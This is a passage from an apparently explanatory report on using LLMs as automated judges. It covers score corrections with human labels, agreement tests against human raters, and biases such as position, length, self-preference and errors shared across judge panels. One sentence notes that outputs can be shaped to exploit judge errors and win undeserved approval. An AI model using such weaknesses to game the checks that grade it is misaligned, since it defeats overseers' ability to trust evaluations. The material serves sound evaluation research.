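The methods also assume the human labels are correct. Im's two labellers often disagreed, so an airline's corrected score might depend on which of them it used. If the supervisors and the judge both pass confident replies that misstate the policy, no correction will remove that mistake.

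### Why each version needs new labels

Because human labels are expensive, a team may want to label a sample from one version and use it to correct the scores of later ones. The table shows the average results if the airline did this with labels from the original version, which had a true pass rate of 90%.

| | Update makes more mistakes of the same kinds | Update makes subtler mistakes |
|---|---|---|
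| True pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Judge's raw score | 84% | 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen with old error rates | 80% | 90.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference with old labels | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Either method with new labels | 80% | 80% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelled sample and the test outputs have different pass rates, because it can account for that difference. They assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. When the judge starts catching a smaller share of bad outputs, a correction based on the old error rates makes the score slightly less accurate than no correction.

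*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of versions of a coding agent, all of which had tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Three LLM judges graded the fixes, and the projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, Li detected a distortion caused by the judge making different mistakes on the two versions. In eight cases, the judge's scores appeared to establish an improvement that the test results did not establish.

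Li also found that the judges accepted more of an agent's failed fixes when the agent was more capable. The pattern also appeared in eight configurations of a second agent on the same bugs. This suggests that the catch rate can fall as systems improve, because a better agent's failures look more like successes. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates increased the typical error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Some of the increase came from noise in the estimated error rates, which the correction also magnifies.

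The reference standard can also be wrong. In a smaller comparison of two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's answer key didn't cover. The reversal was an error only if the company doesn't care about that procedure.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an extreme example of using one correction for two models. On a set of biology exam questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but an LLM judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (Youden's index 0.09), but it did better on Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated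 its lead at about 15 points.

Many teams have the judge periodically regrade a fixed set of labelled outputs. This is a good way to detect changes in the judge, such as those caused by a supplier's update. But, as Li points out, it can't show whether the judge makes different mistakes on a new version of the system being tested, because the fixed set contains none of that version's outputs.

More verdicts from the judge can't reveal the problem either. If the judge prefers longer replies, for example, its verdicts look the same as they would if longer replies were better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone cannot separate quality from a preference for a certain presentation, but that a few trusted labels can test for such a preference.

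### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels. With such a judge and 200 labels, a team cannot do better than it would with 400 labels and no judge, even if the judge grades a million outputs.

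The theorem applies when people and the judge both grade outputs as pass or fail, people label a random sample, and the correction is unbiased however accurate the judge is. The judge must also agree with people on at least half of the outputs, but on no more than the share of outputs that are good. If an assistant's true pass rate is 90%, the theorem covers only judges that agree with people on 50% to 90% of outputs.

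In the first of the proof's two steps, Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades. Only human labels can measure the part of the human grades that the judge's grades don't predict, however many outputs the judge grades.

They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system. For example, if 10 of 100 replies are bad, the most useful judge that makes 10 mistakes fails all 10 bad replies and 10 good ones. Every reply it passes is good, and half of those it fails are bad. Without the judge, the variance of the human grades is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. With it, only the 20% of replies that the judge failed remain uncertain, so the variance is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Each human label used with the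 judge is therefore worth 0.09 ÷ 0.05 = 1.8 labels used without it. If the judge's 10 mistakes were instead to pass all the bad replies, it would pass everything and would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

High agreement does not guarantee savings. Suppose people pass 90% of the replies. A judge that ignored the replies and passed a random 90% of them would agree with people 82% of the time and report the correct average, but its grades would be useless for correcting anything.

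The theorem matters most to developers of the strongest models, who often have to judge a new model with an older one. Other teams can get around the limit in several ways. Judging can be much easier than the task, such as when it only involves checking whether a reply mentions the 24-hour rule. A company may use a cheap model for its assistant and a much stronger one as the judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. Choosing which outputs people label, instead of sampling all of them equally, can also help.

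A judge to which the theorem doesn't apply won't necessarily save many labels. The airline's judge in the example above agrees with the supervisors on 90% of replies, more than the 84% that are good, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it still can't make 200 labels worth more than about 302. When Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings on two well-known benchmarks, the savings from pass-or-fail judges stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem doesn't depend on which models a team uses, though the models in these calculations are now old.

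The savings can be smaller still when a team compares two versions of an agent. In Li's experiment, adding the judge to 80 labelled bug-fixing tasks narrowed the confidence interval for the difference by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks. The two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where they differ, and the judge's scores add less information.

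### Using a corrected score to decide on a release

A team that wants to block bad releases automatically can correct the threshold instead of the score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula that converts the highest acceptable failure rate into a threshold for an imperfect judge's failure rate. The airline's original judge fails 5% of good replies and 60% of bad ones. If the airline will accept up to 10% bad replies, the judge should fail no more than 5% + 0.10 × (60% − 5%) = 10.5% of all replies.

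The threshold also has to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which matters most when the airline can accept very few failures. An assistant with no bad replies would have a reported failure rate of 5%, and one with 1% bad replies would have 5.55%. If the airline estimated the 5% from 200 good replies, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.5 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the two assistants. Having the judge grade more replies would not reduce this error.

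Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing an LLM judge's results state whether the score is raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used and whether they came from the same model. They should also report the judge's error rates on each model, with confidence intervals. If the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable estimate. An airline deciding on an update, for example, might admit that the scores don't show whether the new version is better, and have supervisors label more replies before releasing it.

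## Studies comparing automated graders with human raters

The corrections in the last section use human labels to adjust a judge's average score. Researchers also use human labels to decide whether a judge can replace a person at all. They have people and the judge grade the same outputs, then measure how closely the grades agree. Judges now match people well on some tasks and badly on others, and the level of agreement can depend on which people do the grading.

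### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs that the judge and a person grade the same way. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many of the outputs are good. Suppose a supervisor passes 90 of the airline's replies and fails 10. Judge A passes everything, while Judge B fails eight of the ten bad replies and eight good ones. Both judges agree with the supervisor on 90% of the replies, even though Judge A catches none of the bad ones.

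| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Good replies passed | 90 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

Cohen's kappa is a chance-corrected measure. It gives credit only for agreement beyond what the two graders would reach if each passed its usual share of replies at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

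Judge A passes every reply, so its chance agreement with the supervisor is 90% and its kappa is zero. Judge B passes 84 replies, so its chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 77.2%, and its kappa is (0.90 − 0.772) ÷ 0.228 = 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with several raters and with scales such as 1 to 5. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

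Correlation measures whether the judge gives higher scores to the outputs that people score higher, and ignores any constant difference between their scores. A judge that gives three replies 1, 2 and 3 where a supervisor gives them 3, 4 and 5 has a perfect correlation of 1, even though none of the scores match. That judge could rank two versions of the assistant correctly, but it could not reliably enforce a minimum score of 4, because it would fail the two replies that the supervisor would pass.

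These measures have no natural pass mark, because human raters also disagree with each other. A kappa of 0.56 would be poor if two supervisors reached 0.9 with each other, and very good if they reached only 0.4.

### A test for replacing one rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, deal with this by comparing the judge with individual people. At least three people grade the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 outputs, and so does the judge. The test then has five steps:

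1. Leave out one person and treat the others' grades as the standard.
2. For each output, see whether the judge or the omitted person is closer to the others. The closer one gets a win, and both get one if they tie.
3. Work out the share of outputs on which each got a win. Reduce the person's share by a margin that reflects how much more a person costs, which is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks).
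4. Check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share.
5. Do the same for every other person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them. The proportion it succeeds against is its winning rate.

Suppose three supervisors give identical grades to the airline's 100 replies. Judge B gets a win on 90 replies, and the omitted supervisor gets one on all 100. The expert margin reduces the supervisor's share of wins from 100% to 80%. With 100 replies, Judge B's 90% is significantly higher than 80%, so Judge B succeeds against all three supervisors.

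Judge A gets the same result, even though it never fails anything. A judge with a catch rate of zero can therefore pass the basic test when most outputs are good. Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem in SummEval, a set of news summaries that people had scored from 1 to 5. For consistency with the source article, 89% of the human scores were fives. The only model that passed the test for consistency was Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly fives and whose scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's across the whole dataset. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare grades more weight when one grade dominates. An airline should also check the catch rate.

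The study tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some version of the instructions. Newer models have long overtaken those six, but the differences within datasets are still instructive. In one dataset, four experts had rated chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers on ten qualities. Every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other qualities, and the models often failed on qualities that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. An airline that tested an automated grader only on how it rated the overall quality of bereavement replies could miss a weakness like this.

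The medical evidence from the same study is limited. Six trained raters had scored 500 images of skin lesions for five features used to identify melanoma. Two of the four models that could process images passed overall. All four passed for features involving colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. The raters were not experts, and the task was to describe images, so this is not evidence that a judge can replace a doctor in reviewing a chatbot's medical advice.

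### Judges that have passed

This test is best suited to a narrow task with a clear answer. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tested automated grading of descriptions of neurons, the small computing units inside a language model. In one task, three graduate students and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the same 50 items, choosing which of five descriptions explained why a text had strongly activated a neuron. When each student was left out in turn, Gemini matched the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted student did on an average of 89% of items. The students' corresponding figure was 81%. Gemini succeeded against two of the three students. On a second task, choosing the better of two descriptions, a different Gemini model succeeded against all three.

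This is a good case for automation because the researchers' method alone required about 40,000 five-way choices, far more than three students could make. The descriptions were also the kind of output that the judge would later grade.

Law exams are much harder to grade. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had people and LLM judges mark 45 solutions to German legal problems out of 100, using the same ten criteria. People working without AI wrote 15 of the solutions, people with AI help wrote 15, and LLMs wrote 15. Each solution went to three of the five reviewers, who did not know who or what had written it.

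The three reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The main judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, typically gave a mark 10.8 points from the reviewers' average. If the reviewers' marks followed a normal distribution, a fourth reviewer would typically have been about 13 points from that average, so the judge came at least as close as another person might have.

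On solutions that people wrote with or without AI, GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed the alternative annotator test by succeeding against three of the five reviewers. The other four automated judges failed. Because there were so few reviewers and solutions, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate was wide, from 0.15 to 0.95, and Nagl and colleagues describe the result as promising but not established.

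All six judges had lower winning rates on LLM-written solutions, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell to zero. Sample size may explain part of the fall, since each reviewer had marked only about nine of these solutions, which makes the test hard to pass. But GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers also dropped, from 0.76 to 0.64. In AI testing, the LLM-written solutions are the ones that need grading, so a team that validates its judge on old replies by human staff may overestimate how well it will grade the assistant's replies.

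### How much depends on the task

Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Instead of Human Judges?*, assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 language tasks with human grades. The models they tested reproduced those grades well on some tasks and badly on others. Agreement also varied with the property being graded, the raters' expertise and whether a person or a model had written the text.

Models have improved greatly since then, but the variation remains. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tried 18 LLMs as judges, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Their test is a successor to the alternative annotator test, but it does not need the same people to grade every output. It repeatedly draws three human grades for each output, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how Krippendorff's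 alpha changes. The judge passes if the increase in disagreement (1 minus alpha) is clearly less than 10%. For example, if three people reach an alpha of 0.60, two people and the judge have to stay above 0.56.

Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, this test is better at detecting a judge that passes everything. If Judge A replaced one of the airline's three supervisors, whose ratings are identical, alpha would fall from 1 to 0.47. With Judge B, it would fall to 0.69. Both judges would fail the test because the supervisors never disagree, so any disagreement a judge introduces lowers alpha.

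The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%) when instructed to reason step by step. The figure rose to 47% when each judge used whichever instructions worked best on each dataset, but this is somewhat inflated because it counts the best of up to five attempts on the same items. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one set of instructions. Every judge passed at identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but no judge passed on any of four other datasets, including one on persuasion and one on hate speech.

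These results don't support automating a task just because a team's own staff agree on it. On a dataset called Loneliness, people reached an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them with an automated judge lowered it to 0.61 or less. When people judged the ethics of real-life anecdotes, their alpha was only 0.38, but replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45.

Passing the test also means little when human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets, such as people's preferences between synthetic voices, fall below 0.2.

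Both tests measure whether a judge can replace one rater. The AltRA-Test keeps two people on every panel of three, so it does not show whether a team can safely remove those two as well. Two reviewers can outvote a third who misunderstands a refund rule, but no one can outvote a judge that grades alone.

### Judges that agree with each other

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, give a reason for caution about treating agreement among several LLM judges as a sign that their grades are right, as some teams do. They had GPT-5.4 analyse free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three sets of instructions. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then compared the analyses with the court's own reasoning, marking whether each of four legal steps was present and rating how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had dealt with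 it.

On thoroughness, the automated judges agreed with each other more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). But each judge's scores correlated with the students' average rating at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but follow a pattern that models share rather than human judgement.

The students' low alpha makes the comparison look worse than it is. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and alpha is low because most ratings were fours and fives, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. The effect is even clearer in their marks for whether a step was present. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14 because they hardly ever marked a step as absent, which put chance agreement at about 96%. This is the reverse of the problem with Judge A, whose 90% agreement looked good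 but was meaningless.

The same narrow range limits the correlation any judge could reach. If the alpha of 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's ratings, the reliability of three students' average is 3 × 0.09 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23. Even a judge that scored every analysis at its true quality would then be expected to correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. The best judge, GPT-5.5, reached 0.33, about 70% of that. The weak correlations therefore don't show that the judges were wrong, but they don't justify replacing the students either.

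The judges were, however, slightly less consistent than the students when rating conciseness, with an alpha of 0.08 compared with 0.11. Students and judges ranked the three sets of instructions in the same order on both thoroughness and conciseness, so using the judges would have led to the same choice of best instructions. The judges would have been much less dependable for identifying which individual analyses were shallow.

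### Which people the judge agrees with

Studies often report agreement with "humans" as if all groups of raters were interchangeable. In the SummEval dataset, three experts and five crowdworkers separately scored the same 1,600 summaries on four qualities. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an automated judge score them too. Depending on the quality, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

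The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well, so careless, random scoring does not explain why the judge's scores barely correlated with theirs. The correlation between one crowdworker's scores and the average of the other four was above 0.6. A weak judge does not explain it either. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. When Narayanan tried models of increasing size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed close to zero.

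The experts and crowdworkers seem to have been measuring different things. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 articles. Differences between the systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which depended more on the article being summarised. Narayanan does not claim that either group was right. But the crowdworkers' scores would have been almost useless to a team deciding which system to release, however well an automated judge reproduced them.

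Narayanan used one dataset and one older family of models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The experts also saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones, which probably made them agree more, so the difference between the groups may be partly due to procedure rather than expertise. Even so, the same judge would have seemed adequate or useless depending on which raters the researchers had hired. The airline would need to decide whether it wants a judge that agrees with its supervisors, its lawyers or its customers, because these groups may well disagree about what makes a good refusal.

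An average can also hide disagreement with a smaller group. Omar and colleagues used a dataset in which people of different ages, sexes, ethnic groups and levels of education had rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four AI judges, each using its best instructions, passed when compared with all the raters together. When the researchers compared the judges with each of the 13 demographic groups separately, only Google's small Gemma 3 12B passed for every group. The other three failed with Latinx raters.

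### When more than one grade is defensible

Raters can disagree because one of them has made a mistake, or because the criteria allow more than one reasonable grade. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) studies the second situation. It distinguishes between forced choice, in which a rater must pick one grade, and response sets, in which a rater marks every reasonable grade.

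Suppose ten supervisors grade a reply that explains the refund rule correctly but offers condolences in a single stiff sentence. Six pass it and four fail it, and the automated judge fails it. In one company, the six who passed it think that failing it would be a mistake. In another, all ten think either grade is reasonable and picked one only because the form required it. The forced-choice grades and the judge's 40% agreement with the supervisors are the same in both companies, but six supervisors would object to the judge's grade in the first company and none would in the second.

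A larger sample of forced-choice grades can't separate the two cases, so the airline has to ask its supervisors which grades they would accept. It could then count the judge as wrong only when most supervisors would reject the judge's grade. The extra effort makes most sense for qualities such as tone, where supervisors can reasonably disagree. Whether the assistant paid a forbidden refund has one right answer, so a supervisor who gives a different answer has made a mistake.

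If the supervisors in the first company really disagree about what decent treatment requires, somebody has to settle the policy. Training the judge to match the majority vote would also settle it, but nobody would have decided that the majority was right.

### Mistakes that people and judges share

Agreement with human raters is only a proxy for accuracy, but it can be a good one where the right answer is known. One of Omar and colleagues' datasets consists of small, reliably labeled photographs of things such as animals and vehicles. The average human rater identified 94% of them correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least this accurate passed the AltRA-Test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

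Most grading tasks have no such labels, and comparing a judge with human raters cannot reveal mistakes that both make. Im's two labellers caught the forbidden booking changes that the judge had passed, because they checked the assistant's actions against the policy. If the airline gave its supervisors only the text of the final replies, they might pass the same conversations as the judge. The supervisors and the judge would then agree closely even while the airline kept paying refunds it did not owe.

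Rare failures cause a similar problem even when the supervisors are careful, because a random sample of 100 replies may not contain any. The judge could then agree with the supervisors on every reply without being tested on a serious error. To test whether the judge catches serious errors, the airline has to add replies it already knows are bad.

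## Experiments that expose errors in automated graders

Comparing a judge with human raters shows how often they disagree, but not why. To find out why, researchers keep the quality of an output fixed, change one thing that should not affect the grade, and check whether the grade changes. The airline could show its judge the same two refund replies twice, swapping only their order. If the judge picks whichever reply comes first both times, the airline knows without any human labels that at least one verdict is wrong.

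In a well-known project funded by the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab and presented in 2025, researchers tested judges for 12 biases by making small edits to answers, such as changing the emotional tone. They found weaknesses in even the strongest models of the time. People can exploit errors like these by shaping an output to win approval it doesn't merit. Some of the errors have greatly diminished in newer models, but others have hardly changed.

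### Order of presentation

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 automated judges on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. A judge that ignored the order would choose the first answer half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 8 points away and Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Qwen's verdicts were also among the most repeatable, so rerunning the test with the answers in the same order would not have revealed the problem.

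This average can hide position bias, because a judge that sticks with the first position on one pair and the second on another will seem unbiased. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, counted individual pairs instead. They had four judges from 2024 or 2025 compare similarly long summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, compared with 50% for random choices.

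The verdicts were not random, though. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after. The verdicts that stayed the same after the swap also rarely contradicted one another. They formed a loop, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, in at most 1.7% of the sets of three that could be checked, compared with 25% for coin tosses.

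Zarei and colleagues think that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better, so they let the judges answer "equal" and asked them to reflect before choosing. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between a judge's answers for the two orders by 44% to 65%. The judges assessed separate criteria both with and without these changes, so the experiment does not show how much separate criteria help on their own. The measure also favors judges that often answer "equal", because a judge that gave that answer for every pair would show no disagreement.

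A judge that shows little position bias on one task may show a lot on another. In Norman and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split between the two positions. But on the news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders once. The airline should therefore test its judge for this bias on the airline's own replies. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the cost, and count a changed verdict as a tie.

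Order can affect an automated grader's scores even when it grades one reply at a time instead of comparing replies. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that judges favour scores at certain positions in a rubric's list of options. For most models, grading with the list in a few random orders was enough to reduce this bias. This improved agreement with people mainly for models with a strong bias.

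### Length and style

Early LLM judges had a reputation for preferring long answers. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons when the summarising models chose their own lengths. The researchers then used a program to count the words and had the models revise each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. With these revised summaries, the longer one won 57%, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

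It is unclear how much of the 74% was bias, because a longer summary can contain more of the article. Norman and colleagues found almost no connection between length and verdicts, with a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. In Zarei and colleagues' uncontrolled comparisons, the correlation was about 0.25. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, so better models do not explain the difference, which probably comes from the tasks or the instructions. Neither group ran the cleaner test of padding an answer with useless words and having the judge grade it again.

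Fixing the length makes sense for comparing summarisers, but the airline needs to grade its assistant's replies at the length customers will receive. It could check a word limit with code and test the judge on padded copies of good replies.

Language can also affect the score. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. An airline whose assistant scored lower in Icelandic than in English might try to fix the assistant when the fault was in the judge.

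### Rubrics and rating scales

The wording of a rubric matters less than it once did. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rate how positive or toxic sentences were, while varying the rating scale and the amount of detail in the instructions. Across all versions, the judges' average scores typically differed from people's by only 0.11 points on a scale of 1 to 7.

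Some combinations did much worse. Changing only the scale moved the average score by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than halfway up the scale. Detailed instructions with examples reduced the average error on toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points but made little difference to positivity ratings. If the airline changes its scale or rubric, it should also regrade replies from the assistant's old version, or it may mistake the effect of the new scale or rubric for a change in the assistant.

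Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models mark 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answer supplied. The judges were right 96.5% of the time, and reducing their reasoning made no difference. The kind of mistake did vary. Detailed instructions lowered the share of errors in which a judge passed a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points. The average judge made only about 21 errors, so 28.9 points is about six answers, but these could still matter if each were a refund that the airline did not owe.

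The study would have missed errors that nearly every judge made, because the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and instructions agreed on an answer. This rule settled 553 of the 600 cases.

### Preference for the judge's own outputs

A model acting as a judge may score its own answers highly because they are better, so a test for self-preference must separately establish which answers are correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions and mark six models' answers to them. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Five of the models graded all the answers. On average, they passed wrong answers more often when grading their own, especially when they had no correct answer for comparison.

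Automated graders may favour their own text because it is usually easy for them to predict, and *Fairness or Fluency?* describes evidence that they favour such text. They may also overlook their own errors, because a model that made a mistake once is likely to make it again when grading.

Using a different model as the judge only partly solves the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade answers from many other models. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% to 41%.

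*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. These judges are old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries.

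### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues' main finding was that a judge is much worse at grading answers to questions that it can't answer itself. They asked GPT-4o to choose the correct answer from two. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, depended heavily on whether it had answered the question correctly when it took the test:

| What GPT-4o had to compare the answers with | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong |
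|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Giving the judge its own answer made it grade worse on the questions it had got wrong, presumably because it then rewarded answers that repeated its mistake. An expert's answer removed most of the gap and let Qwen2.5 7B grade better than GPT-4o did without one.

Current models would get far more of these questions right, which should make them better judges of the answers. But a judge about as capable as the assistant it grades may get many of the same questions wrong, and so miss the errors the team needs to find. If the airline's assistant miscalculates the 24-hour refund window for a ticket bought in another time zone, a judge that makes the same mistake will pass the reply, however carefully the airline words the rubric.

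Reference answers help only if they are right. When Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges subtly wrong ones, kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for no reference. Wrong references are a real risk, since 15 of the 40 answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Answers that GPT-4o wrote and experts verified worked nearly as well as those the experts wrote themselves, with a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.69. A specialist can therefore save time by having a model draft the reference answers, but still needs to check them.

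A reference answer can also make a judge less accurate when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a judge checked news summaries for errors. The errors it reported were more accurate when it was given the original article, but adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of that improvement. The airline should give its judge the refund policy when grading an explanation, and use reference answers only for questions with a single right answer, such as the amount due.

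A judge may not follow its reference, even when the reference is correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often failed to follow the reference when researchers swapped in one that contradicted what the models had learned in training. An airline with an unusual refund rule should therefore check that its judge applies the rule as written.

Models of different kinds can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheap decision model, even when the judges reasoned at length. The overlap remained when they tried more expensive models from the same companies. The models shared these errors even though the rubric had been split into single criteria. Some of the errors may be disagreements with the human raters, who may have followed unwritten conventions.

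### Why panels of judges often disappoint

Using several judges can catch more bad replies than using one, but only if the judges miss different replies. Suppose three judges each catch 80% of the airline's bad replies. If their misses are independent, a majority vote catches about 90%. Rejecting every reply that at least one judge fails catches about 99%, but it also rejects more good replies. If all three judges miss the same replies, both methods still catch only 80%.

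Real panels seem to be closer to the second case. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

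effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For this panel, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as no more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, against 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

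These results may make panels look worse than they are. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" were readings that many people also chose. A team without human labels also can't identify the best judge, and it would have done better with the panel than with a judge chosen at random, since the nine judges averaged 67.5%.

Comparing the panel members' answers may not reveal the errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if models consistently make the same mistake, their answers don't contradict each other. Combining graders that use different evidence makes more sense. In Im's experiment, code that checked the database caught forbidden changes that the LLM judge had passed.

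### Evidence that never reaches the judge

Judges can also fail together because they all receive the same incomplete record. *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that browse websites, describes a correct answer based on a photograph. An earlier grading step had converted the evidence to text without the visual details, so all three judges failed to recognise that the answer was correct.

Using a better automated judge does little to make up for missing source material. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho asked three judges whether claims were supported by a source. They scored each judge by averaging the share of bad claims it caught and the share of good claims it passed, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the source easily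 beat the best one without it. On another task, the 11% of the source most relevant to the answer was almost as useful as the whole, so a team doesn't need to send the judge every document.

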